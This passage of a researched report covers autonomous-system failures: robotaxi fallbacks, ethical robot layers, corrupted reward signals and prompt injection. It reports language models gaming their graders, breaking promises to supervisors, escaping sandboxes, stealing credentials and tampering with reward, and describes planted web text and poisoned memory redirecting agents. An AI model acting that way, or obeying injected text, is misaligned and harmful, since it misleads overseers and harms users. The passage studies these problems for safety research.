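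Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights, which its cars treat as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm its decision, and the power cut caused a surge of requests that delayed the answers. Some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

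Asking remote staff for help can work well for one car but fail when a whole fleet does it at once. Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests a minute and normally receive 20. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 150 a minute, the queue grows by 50 a minute. After ten minutes, 500 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to answer. Any team sized for ordinary days would have the same problem. This is a common-cause failure of the fallback action, because one event makes many cars call for help and may also cut the connection they need to do so.

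Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford CIS, observed that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to move them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote system treats each car separately.

eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* reports that Waymo attributed the gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dark signals. This is plausible, since police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions, but it doesn't explain why cars that could cross most dark signals had to wait at others. During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. According to Smart Cities Dive, it later began a software update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. The update should reduce the number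 of requests, though a different city-wide event could cause a new surge.

### Stopping, slowing down or asking a person

The best fallback action depends on what has failed and how much time is left:

| Fallback action | What it requires | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | working brakes and enough room | the machine becomes an obstacle |
| Pull over, then stop | correct perception and position | the fault may affect the manoeuvre itself |
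| Continue more slowly | enough working parts to drive | the fault may be worse than the system has detected |
| Hand over to a person | time, attention and often a data connection | the answer may come too late |

Stopping in place depends on the fewest other parts, so it is usually the best choice when the car may have hit someone or can't tell where it is. Besides the problems on motorways and in aircraft mentioned earlier, it becomes a worse option when hundreds of cars stop at once.

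Slowing down is often a better first response to doubt. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, which made the 10 m error in the earlier braking example harmless. It also gives the car more time to replan or get help. The rover's speed zones do this, and Synergistic Simplex does it by releasing the accelerator. But the car has to detect that something is wrong, and no speed is safe if an obstacle has disappeared from its data.

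People are more useful for decisions that can wait, such as how to get past a closed road, than for emergencies like those in Tempe and on the 737 MAX. A remote operator also has a delayed and partial view. A machine that requests human help therefore needs a safe default for when nobody answers, and whoever runs the fleet should test that default with all the machines waiting at once.

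## Can a machine keep to ethical rules when its inputs are wrong?

A machine can obey its ethical rules perfectly and still hurt someone, because its software applies the rules to its estimate of the world. If that estimate leaves out a person, a rule against hitting people won't protect them. Researchers have proved that some robots choose correctly given the information they have, but the proofs don't show that the information is true. The rules are also easy to corrupt. In one experiment, changing a single line of code made a helpful robot work against its partner.

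### Ethical governors and ethical layers

An ethical layer predicts the results of possible actions and uses ethical rules to block or rank those actions. It works much like a safety layer, but its rules can cover more than avoiding collisions. For example, they can cover obeying orders or sparing hospitals in war.

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) traces the first working system for keeping a machine to ethical rules to the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues, who designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. The governor intercepts any command to use lethal force. It turns the available data into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", and compares them with prohibitions and obligations from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack breaks a prohibition, or no obligation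 calls for it, the governor vetoes it. Otherwise, it looks for the weapon and release position that would do the least collateral damage.

In one simulated test, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. But the governor would find no violation if the cemetery were missing from its data. The design assumes that the weapon can identify targets accurately, and the tests supplied the relevant facts in advance.

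A governor that can only veto actions can't make a robot rescue someone. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) built an ethical layer that can also redirect the robot. The robot's controller generates several possible actions. A simulation predicts where the robot and a nearby person would end up after each one, and an evaluation program scores each prediction. If one action scores clearly higher than the rest, the layer makes the controller carry it out. The cycle repeats about once a second.

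The ethical layer was tested on a small humanoid robot, with a second robot standing in for a human. Its rules were Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own safety. The robot avoided a dangerous spot when nothing else was at stake, but went there when ordered to. It also postponed following an order so it could intercept the second robot, which was walking towards danger. Four overhead cameras tracked both robots, so the tests didn't depend on the robot's own perception.

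### Wrong facts, wrong predictions and wrong scores

An ethical layer needs facts (who is present, and where), predictions (what an action will cause) and scores (how bad each result would be). An error in any of these can lead to the same harmful action.

Suppose a delivery robot approaches a spot where someone may be standing. Stopping costs 1 unit, and hitting a person costs 100. The robot should stop if the expected cost of continuing is greater than the cost of stopping:

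p × q × 100 > 1

Here p is the probability that a person is there, and q is the probability that the robot would hit that person if it continued. If a collision is certain, q is 1 and the robot stops whenever p exceeds 0.01. Suppose the true value of p is 0.3, so that continuing has an expected cost of 30. Any of these errors would keep the robot moving:

| Error | Calculated cost of continuing | Action |
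|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 × 1 × 100 = 30 | stops |
| Facts: a faulty detector reports p as 0.001 | 0.001 × 1 × 100 = 0.1 | continues |
| Prediction: the simulation assumes people nearly always step aside, so q is 0.02 | 0.3 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.6 | continues |
| Scoring: someone has changed the cost of hitting a person to 1 | 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3 | continues |

In all three faulty cases, the robot obeys its rule while the true expected cost is still 30.

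Vanderelst and Winfield's layer could go wrong in similar ways. It calculates a person's safety from d, the predicted final distance from the danger in metres:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

The ethical layer disregards orders and the robot's own safety when a person's safety value is 0.75 or less, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.36 m from the danger. A person who would end up 0.3 m away has a safety value of 0.62, so protecting that person takes priority. If a tracking error makes that distance appear to be 0.5 m, the calculated value is 0.92 and the robot may follow its orders instead.

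The prediction can also fail, because the simulation assumes that people walk in a straight line and stop when the robot comes within 0.5 m. This was true of the second robot, which was programmed to stop, but a real person might walk around the obstacle. In *Machine Ethics*, a 2019 overview, Winfield, Michael and colleagues add that a robot has to recognise both a person and the risk to that person. For example, a frail person is in more danger than a fit one, and a nurse standing nearby changes the situation again.

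### The "Dark Side" experiments

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) describes an experiment that targeted the scoring. The experiment again used two humanoid robots, each 60 cm tall, with one playing the human. The floor had two "buttons", which a robot pressed by walking onto them. One brought a reward and the other a penalty. Only the assistant robot knew which was which.

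The assistant could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button. It worked out which button the "human" was heading for, predicted the result of each of its five options and scored them. The scoring formula was the same as before, except that d was now the distance from the wrong button. Standing on the wrong button scored 0.08, and standing well away from it scored almost 1.

The researchers then changed the line that decided whose result counted:

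| Version | Score used | "Human" heads for the right button | "Human" heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | the human's result | does nothing | points to the right button, and the human switches |
| Competitive | the robot's own result | takes the right button and blocks the human | takes the right button and lets the human go wrong |
| Aggressive | the human's result with a minus sign | points to the wrong button, and the human switches | does nothing |

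The aggressive robot gained nothing from its behaviour. The minus sign gave the highest score to the worst result for the "human". The facts and predictions were correct in all three versions, so better sensors would not have helped and would have made the aggressive robot more effective.

Vanderelst and Winfield discuss three ways a robot with an ethical layer could end up behaving unethically outside a laboratory. A dishonest manufacturer could build in subtle unethical behaviour, a user or engineer could choose bad settings, or a hacker could alter the rules of an entire fleet of cars. They regard hacking as the most serious risk, because an ethical layer concentrates control over the robot's behaviour in a small number of rules. Encryption and authentication would help, but probably not against determined attackers who steal the keys.

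Vanderelst and Winfield became more pessimistic about ethical robots over time. In an early version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), they still advocated such robots, provided that laws and other forms of governance prevented misuse. By 2018, they thought that even strong governance left "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

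### Is an ethical layer worth the risk?

The experiments are good evidence that a tiny change can reverse a robot's behaviour, but they don't show that an outsider could easily make that change, because the researchers edited their own program.

Leaving out the ethical layer would not remove the danger either. A self-driving car already tracks pedestrians and predicts their paths to avoid them, and an attacker who could rewrite its planner could make it favor collisions by reversing the sign of the collision penalty. But an ethical layer does give an attacker more to exploit when it models what people want and whom they trust. For example, the aggressive robot's trick of pointing to the wrong button worked only because the "human" followed its advice.

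Like other safety layers, an ethical layer can also block a harmful command from a faulty or hacked controller, provided the same attack hasn't reached the layer, and engineers can inspect it separately from the controller.

A designer could reduce the risk by letting the ethical layer veto actions but not start them. A corrupted layer could then approve a bad action or block a good one, but it couldn't start a harmful action itself. But the robot would no longer step in to protect someone. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues argue in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that an ethical robot must be able to start actions, because doing nothing can also cause harm. A compromise is to let the ethical layer propose actions and have an independent safety layer check them for collisions. This would stop a corrupted ethical layer from driving the robot into someone,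 but not from giving bad advice, which involves no collision.

### What a proof of ethical choice covers

Some researchers have gone beyond inspection and proved that a machine follows its ethical rules. They usually write the decision software as a BDI agent, a program with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief here is a statement the program currently treats as true. A program called a model checker then explores every possible course of events in a model to test whether the agent ever breaks a given rule.

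Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, applied this method to an unmanned aircraft. In one scenario, its brakes fail on the runway and a planner offers three routes. Each carries risks, which the researchers ranked from 1 (least serious) to 4:

| Route | Risks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | damage to itself (1), hitting runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | damage to itself (1), hitting a person (3) |
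| Continue straight on | hitting a manned aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left because the worst risk on that route is less serious than the worst risk on any other. The researchers also ran the model checker on another scenario, in which an oncoming aircraft could appear or disappear at any moment. It confirmed that whenever the agent's plan violated an ethical concern, every other untried plan violated one at least as serious. The model was very small, and each check covered 54 states in under half a minute.

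The proof depends on information from outside the agent. The planner labels each route with its risks. If the planner failed to label the route towards the manned aircraft, the agent would choose that route and still satisfy the proof. The program also concludes that all is well unless it has a belief that the brakes have failed, so a brake sensor that fails silently would leave it preparing for take-off.

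The ranks are another weak point. The program extract in the paper lists them in reverse, with 4 for damage to the aircraft itself and 1 for hitting the manned aircraft. This is probably a misprint, since the agent turned left as intended, whereas under the paper's definitions those ranks would make it fly straight at the manned aircraft. A model checker can detect such a reversal if the researchers state the intended order separately from the program, but it can't detect one that an attacker makes after the check.

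Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, acknowledge the main limit in their wording. The agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The same limit is visible in Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, where a simulated robot tries to keep two people from falling into a hole. The researchers could not prove that nobody falls in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a person. For each person, they did prove the following:

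If the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never believe that the person has fallen in.

This statement is entirely about beliefs, so it would remain true even if a sensor failed to register the fall. In earlier physical tests of a similar design, small robots played all the parts, including the humans. The ethical robot diverted a single human every time, but with two humans it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in only 9%. A robot that chooses the right action may still be too late to help.

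Some researchers still propose checking what a robot believes. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) suggests checking that a robot will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location". A robot with a wrong position estimate could meet that requirement without reaching the goal.

Bremner and colleagues were the first to verify the ethical reasoning in a real robot's controller. Their model checker tried every combination of inputs, so the result holds whatever the sensors report. They say this proves that the robot acts for the right reasons, but not that it always does the right thing.

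Their proof also leaves out some numbers that affect the robot's ethics. In their tests, anything within 1 m of a certain object was in danger, and the software treated 1.5 m as a safe distance for the "human". If someone lowered the safe distance to 0.5 m, the software would treat 0.6 m and 1.4 m as equally safe, and might choose the action that left the "human" at 0.6 m because it suited the robot's task better. The proof would still hold, because it takes the result of each safety comparison as an input.

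### A rule that kept people in a burning house

Scoring errors can happen without an attacker. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a simulated smart home that used the principle of double effect, which forbids, among other things, using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The designers assigned a value of −1 to having the lights on, because they use electricity, and +10 to people's safety.

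When a fire broke out at night, the house had to turn on the lights so people could see their way out. The total value was +9, but turning on the lights was a "bad" effect and a necessary step towards the good one, so the software ruled out the evacuation. The facts and predictions were correct, and the software applied the principle as written.

Dennis and Fisher use this case to argue that approval by the people affected is not enough, since few of them would notice such a consequence in a list of rules. They recommend checking both that the program follows its ethical theory and that it does the right thing in specific situations, such as always evacuating in a fire. The second check is more useful here because the house would have passed the first.

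These checks are easiest when someone has written the rules down. According to Dennis and Fisher, current methods may be unable to formally verify systems that learn their ethics purely from data, so developers have to rely on testing. The same difficulty would arise for a robot that uses a language model to judge whether an action is ethical. The language model might rank a fire above the electricity bill, but a model checker would have no explicit list of rules to examine. The language model would also still need input reporting the fire.

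### Uncertain facts and uncertain values

A robot can allow for the possibility that its detector is broken. In the delivery example, suppose that a broken detector's reading is worthless, and that without a reading the chance of a person being there is 0.3. If the detector has a probability f of being broken, the robot should use

p = (1 − f) × 0.001 + f × 0.3

This exceeds the stopping threshold of 0.01 once f is above about 3%. If the robot has reason to doubt the detector that much, it should stop even when the detector reports almost no risk. It needs evidence for that doubt, such as a reading from a second sensor or a failed self-test. An attacker who can also hide that evidence can keep f low.

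Uncertainty about values is harder to handle. Suppose the designers think there is an 80% chance that the right penalty for hitting a person is 100 and a 20% chance that it is 1,000. The average is 280, which lowers the stopping threshold from 0.01 to about 0.0036. The robot is now more cautious, but the faulty reading of 0.001 is still too low to stop it. Compensating for the bad sensor would take a penalty above 1,000, which would also make a robot with a working detector stop far more often.

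Averaging also assumes that different moral views can share a scale. Someone who thinks a robot must never knowingly endanger a person may not accept any number for that danger. Ranking avoids this problem, and the unmanned aircraft ranked violations without assigning them numbers. But its ranking ignored how likely or severe each violation was, so a remote risk to a person would outweigh near-certain damage to the runway lights. Dennis and colleagues also point out that a machine in two overlapping situations may have no ranking between two of its concerns.

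Experts disagree about some cases. Winfield and colleagues report a test in which five ethicists judged a machine's decisions, and agreement ranged from 75% to 100% depending on the subject. The most disputed question was whether a carer should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try to change the patient's mind. When the answer is this uncertain and there is time, asking a person is usually better than calculating a more precise score.

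*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) extends ethical governors with a running total, called "mechanical guilt", of deviations from acceptable behaviour. This total could reveal a robot that keeps taking small risks, each of which looks tolerable on its own. It would probably not reveal the delivery robot's faulty detector, because every decision would look acceptable by the detector's own figures.

### Locked or adjustable rules

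Vanderelst and Winfield think the best protection against bad settings is to have no settings, so that neither users nor support engineers can change the ethical rules. But then neither group could correct a mistake in the rules. The owners of the smart home, for example, would have needed some way to correct the value of the lights.

Arkin's governor is a sensible compromise. It stores the laws of war separately from the rules for a particular mission, and changing the laws of war requires two-key permission. A home robot could work similarly. Its owner might choose how often it gives reminders, while any change to the penalty it assigns to injuring someone would need approval from two people and a new round of tests. The law may also set some rules. Winfield and colleagues cite a 2017 German ruling that forbids distinctions based on age or gender when an accident is unavoidable.

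The designer also has to decide what happens when the robot can't confirm that its rules are genuine. In the 2016 version of their paper, Vanderelst and Winfield suggested that a failed check with a secure server should disable the robot. In 2018, they suggested disabling only the ethical rules and letting the robot keep running without them. Disabling the robot lets an attacker stop it by blocking its connection, and an ordinary network failure could stop a whole fleet. If only the rules are disabled, an attacker can remove them in the same way. Disabling the robot is probably better if it is slow and can stop safely. A car in traffic would need a third option, such as continuing with a locked local copy of the rules until it can park.

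### Who is responsible when tampering causes harm?

Vanderelst and Winfield regard robots as tools, so responsibility always lies with people. Tampering makes it harder to decide which people. An attacker who deliberately reverses a robot's scoring is clearly to blame for the harm, but a manufacturer who left the scoring file unprotected or an operator who ignored a security update may share the responsibility. An attack doesn't excuse them if they could have foreseen it and prevented it at a reasonable cost. How much each of them owes the victim depends on the law, which may differ between countries.

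An authorised change is easier to trace than a secret one. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype "responsibility advisor" for weapons and discusses the consequences of letting operators override the system. If an operator has to give a name and a reason for an override, investigators know whom to ask. But a hacker who uses that operator's password can make an innocent person look responsible.

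Investigators also need to know which part of the system was wrong. Bremner and colleagues equipped their robot with an "ethical black box", which records positions, the available actions, their predicted results, the agent's beliefs and the rule it applied. In the delivery example, a record like this would show whether the robot used a probability of 0.001 or a cost of 1. That probability would point to the detector or its supplier, and that cost to whoever had access to the scoring. The record could not show that 0.001 was false, so investigators would need separate evidence, such as raw sensor data or footage from another camera.

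Who can examine the records also matters. When Bremner and colleagues wrote in 2019, companies that fitted data recorders to partly automated vehicles let only their own experts examine the data. A manufacturer could therefore be investigating its own negligence, which is a good reason to give independent investigators access.

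## What happens when the corrupted signal is the one a system learns from?

A false reading usually stops affecting a machine that is no longer learning once the sensor recovers, but an error in the signal a system learns from can keep affecting its behaviour after the sensor is repaired. Training also makes the error matter more, because it leads the system towards situations where the signal is falsely high.

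In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the total. The reward may come from a sensor, a person, or a program that scores the result, called a grader. Random noise in the reward does little lasting harm, since errors that are too high and too low cancel out over many attempts. An error that always occurs in the same situation doesn't cancel out, so the system learns from it as if it were correct.

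### The robot in the shower

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. They distinguish the true reward, which reflects what the designers want, from the observed reward, which is the number the robot receives. For each state s, meaning a situation the robot can be in,

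observed reward(s) = C(s, true reward(s))

where C is the corruption function. Where the sensor works, C leaves the reward unchanged. In the shower, C turns every reward into 1.

Suppose a cleaning robot can work in four places, with these invented rewards:

| Place | True reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bedroom | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hall | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shower | 0 | 1 |

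The robot's estimate for each place starts at 0 and moves halfway to the observed reward on each visit. After three visits, the estimate for the shower is 0.875, higher than the estimate for the kitchen can ever be. A robot that goes wherever the estimate is highest will then stay in the shower and lose 0.8 per step compared with working in the kitchen.

A falsely low reading would do less damage here. If the sensor read 0 in the kitchen, the robot would clean the bedroom instead and lose only 0.1 per step.

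If the robot is still learning when someone repairs the sensor, each new reading of 0 halves the estimate for the shower, and the robot soon leaves. If training has ended, it stays in the shower. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a mostly harmless problem of this kind, in which a reward signal favoured mentions of goblins and other creatures. The company removed the signal and filtered its training data, but its model GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees who tested the model immediately noticed its frequent mentions of goblins.

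### Why no method works in every case

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward a system gets than it could have got with full knowledge of its situation. They prove that if the true rewards and the corruption could be anything, every method's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst method.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, which has the same observed rewards but replaces each true reward r with 1 − r:

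| Place | Observed in both worlds | True reward, first world | True reward, mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Bedroom | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Hall | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The robot receives the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Whatever it does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step. The best possible rewards are 0.8 in the first world and 1 in the mirror world, which add up to 1.8. Its regrets, the gaps between the best possible rewards and its true rewards, therefore add up to 0.8 per step, so at least one must be 0.4 or more. Staying in the kitchen gives a regret of 0 in the first world and 0.8 in the mirror world, and staying in the shower gives the reverse. Splitting the time equally gives 0.4 in each, the lowest worst-case regret possible.

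The theorem shows that no method can always recover the true reward from the observed reward alone, without an assumption about where the sensor works. This result covers the worst case, regardless of how likely that case is. A designer who has tested the sensor in the kitchen can rule out the mirror world, where the sensor is wrong everywhere except in the shower. The theorem doesn't imply that reinforcement learning usually fails, or that all methods are equally good in practice.

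Everitt and colleagues also considered worlds that meet some reasonable assumptions, where only a few states are corrupt, good states are plentiful, and the robot can go anywhere and stay there. A robot that maximises observed reward can still end up in a corrupt state such as the shower. So can a more careful robot that treats the reading only as evidence of the true reward, because it eventually settles on the state whose reading looks most promising, and that state may be corrupt.

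### Evidence from other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot whose reward sensor is faulty in the shower can learn about the shower only by standing in it. One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled reinforcement learning, is to let the robot learn about a state while it is somewhere else. For example, it could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

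A robot can provably learn a state's true reward if it gets evidence about that state from at least one place known to be uncorrupted, or from more than 2q places, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt places. If q is 1, three places are enough. For example, evidence gathered in the shower puts the shower's reward at 1, but evidence gathered in the kitchen and the bedroom correctly puts it at 0. The robot can rely on the majority, as in voting among redundant sensors.

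Some kinds of evidence meet this condition more easily than others. A person can carefully evaluate the robot's behaviour in the laboratory, where engineers have checked the equipment. Stories about how people behave can describe almost any state from anywhere. Watching a person act is less reliable, because it mostly provides evidence about states a few steps away.

The remedy assumes that corruption depends on where the robot is and not on which state it is learning about. This is plausible for a sensor that water has short-circuited. But a supervisor who mistakenly thinks the shower is a good place to stand will give the same wrong answer in every room, so the vote will fail from a common cause. The proof also assumes that the robot always knows which state it is in, that the number of states is finite, and that the robot can reach all of them.

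### Random choice among good options

When no outside evidence is available, the system can pursue the highest reward less aggressively. In quantilisation, it picks at random from states whose observed reward is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the cleaning robot would choose among all four places and get an average true reward of 0.525, instead of 0 in the shower. It would still have a one in four chance of choosing the shower.

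The odds improve when there are more good options. Suppose at most q of N states are corrupt and high rewards are common, so that, for example, at least half the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more. If the robot can also stay in any state it chooses, then with the best threshold its average regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

This is 0.36 if one state in 25 is corrupt and 0.06 if one in 1,000 is. Random choice helps because a system that maximises reward selects corrupt states for having the highest readings, rather than reaching them by chance.

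Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, the goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had 0.1. They compared quantilisation with Q-learning, a standard method, in 100 runs of a million steps each. The average true rewards were:

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilisation, threshold 0.2 | Quantilisation, threshold 0.8 |
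|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

With four goal tiles, all three systems had an average observed reward of about 0.92, so a developer could not have told them apart from that number alone. The average of 0.05 is puzzling, because an even choice between one goal tile and the corrupt tile should average 0.45. Results also varied widely between runs, because a quantilising system that picks the corrupt tile stays there.

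In most real tasks, a system can't earn reward by staying in one state, so it has to choose between whole strategies. Choosing at random among high-scoring strategies may not help if they all get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues designed a version of random choice that avoids this problem, but it has to evaluate every possible fixed strategy, and they call it unsuitable for practical use.

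### Accident, outsider or the system itself

The 2017 model uses the same corruption function whether the cause is a broken sensor, an attacker or the system's own actions, but in practice the defences differ. Engineers have a good chance of finding an accidental error by testing the sensor in many situations. An outsider might alter the human ratings that developers use to train a grader. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) lists such poisoning attacks among the threats researchers have studied. Authentication and restricted access can keep many outsiders from the data.

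These measures are less useful when the system's permitted actions affect its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) separates two problems that people often call "reward hacking". In the first, the grader works as designed but is a poor measure of what its designers wanted, so the remedy is a better measure. In the second, called wireheading, the system interferes with the measurement, so the remedy is to keep the reward out of the system's control.

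Everitt and colleagues left open the case in which a system can influence the corruption. Later theory, summarised in *The Veto Variable* (2026), examines when a system has an incentive to do so. Suppose a cleaning robot could rewire its reward rule to give 1 for a dirty floor. Rewiring scores 1 if the robot judges plans by the reward it would later receive, but 0 if it judges them by its current rule, because the floor stays dirty. Judging plans by the current rule removes the incentive to change that rule, but doesn't correct a rule that is already wrong. The robot might also cover its dirt sensor, which leaves the rule intact but gives it false data. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) draws the same distinction between tampering with a reward function and tampering with its inputs.

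Two experiments let small learning systems control a signal they learned from in DoorKey, a grid puzzle in which the system fetches a key to open a door. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), 11 of 20 training runs solved the puzzle with the task reward alone. Adding a reward signal modelled on satisfying a bodily need raised this to 20 of 20. But when the system could satisfy the need by pressing a button, it did worse than with no extra signal. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) tested a different extra signal, and successful runs fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20 when the system could reset that signal.

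Late in training, the systems in the second experiment pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, less often than the 14.3% expected from random actions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the button ruined learning than that the systems pressed it compulsively. But a few presses may be enough to keep the unmet need low. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, pressing on about 6% of steps kept it at an average of 0.035, on a scale capped at 0.75.

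### Language models that game their graders

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning at large scale, often using automatic graders. The experiment closest to the 2017 theory is *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used graders with known biases, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. Because the biases were known, the experiment could track a clean score alongside the biased one. In the runs where models learned to exploit the bias, the biased score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. In two other settings, the models did not learn to exploit the bias.

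A model can earn reward without any concept of a grader, just as the shower robot needs only a high estimate for the shower. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models go further and act on their beliefs about the grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Another copy got documents stating the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor:

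| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward finishing | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which is strong evidence that the late version's behaviour on this task depended on what it believed the grader wanted. These versions were not the finished product, and the size of the trend varied between tasks. But the result goes beyond the 2017 theory, in which a system changes its behaviour only after observing rewards, because here a new belief about the grader was enough to change it.

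To study how far such behaviour can spread, Richard Qi and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew to be open to cheating. They describe the results in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026). The model learned to cheat, and in simulated tests it also broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward function. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model seemed well behaved in tests without a clear grader, so ordinary safety tests could easily have missed the problem.

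Qi and colleagues deliberately left out Anthropic's usual precautions, so the experiment shows what unchecked cheating can lead to, not how a typical model behaves. They tentatively suggest that cheating in training contributed to recent incidents in which AI models attacked real systems. Anthropic later investigated the biased reasoning in one of its own incidents and found no single root cause in training.

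These results match the theory's central prediction, that training can raise the observed reward while lowering the true one. The problem is worse than with the shower robot, which misbehaves only in the shower, because a language model can carry what it learned from a faulty grader into new situations. Teaching a model good values beforehand may not prevent this. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), models that had received such training still learned to cheat on coding tasks, including tasks they had not seen before.

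In another respect, the theory may be too pessimistic. It assumes that the system eventually tries every state, but a language model may never find the flaw in its grader. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many variations of reinforcement learning in which models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits. More capable models may not need the prompt, and Anthropic expects cheating in training to become harder to reduce as models advance.

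The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026). This is an improvement for users, but it doesn't show why the models cheat less. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model trying to do the task and a model trying to get a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards honest work.

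## How do false inputs spread through language-model agents and robots?

A false input can do more harm to a language-model agent than to a braking system, because the agent may treat it as an instruction as well as a fact. One sentence on a web page can change what the agent does next, and if the agent saves it in memory, it can affect later tasks too. Designs that keep untrusted text away from the planning are good at stopping injected instructions but less good at stopping false facts, and the strictest ones leave many ordinary tasks undone. Adding more agents does not reliably help, and in some experiments it made the result less safe.

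### From a web page to a calendar

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the control loop that most agents share. The agent's software assembles a text called the context, starting with the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model processes the context and outputs either an answer or a request for a tool, such as a web browser or a calendar. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The context therefore serves as the state estimate, and the tools serve as both sensors and actuators.

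Nothing in a language model's context enforces a boundary between instructions and other text. Prompt injection exploits this with text or images that the model wrongly treats as instructions. Unlike most perception faults, it can change the rules a system follows as well as the data it receives. A faulty LiDAR can give braking software too large a distance, but it can't change the rule that the car brakes at 30 m. A web page can change both an agent's data and its rules, because data and instructions reach the model through the same channel.

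Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to find out when the town library opens on Saturday and put a visit in the calendar. The library's page lists a 10 am opening, but a visitor's comment below that tells AI assistants to enter all library visits at 6 am. If the model treats the comment as an instruction, it sends the calendar tool a request for a 6 am entry. The calendar accepts the request because it is valid and comes from an authorised program.

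The mistake can also carry over into later tasks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so many agents save notes for later use. This one might save "the user prefers library visits at 6 am". Even if the library deleted the comment the same day, the assistant would read its own note next month and choose 6 am again. By then nothing would show that the "preference" came from a stranger, and the second booking would add another record that seems to confirm it.

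### How long a stored error lasts

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in five memory systems, using the model GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent worked through 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks. The researchers added a malicious instruction to one tool result in the first task, then did not interfere again.

| Memory system | Later tasks in which memory returned the instruction | Later tasks in which the agent carried it out |
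|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 21% |
| Memora | 86% | 20% |
| Letta | 65% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 8% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 8% |

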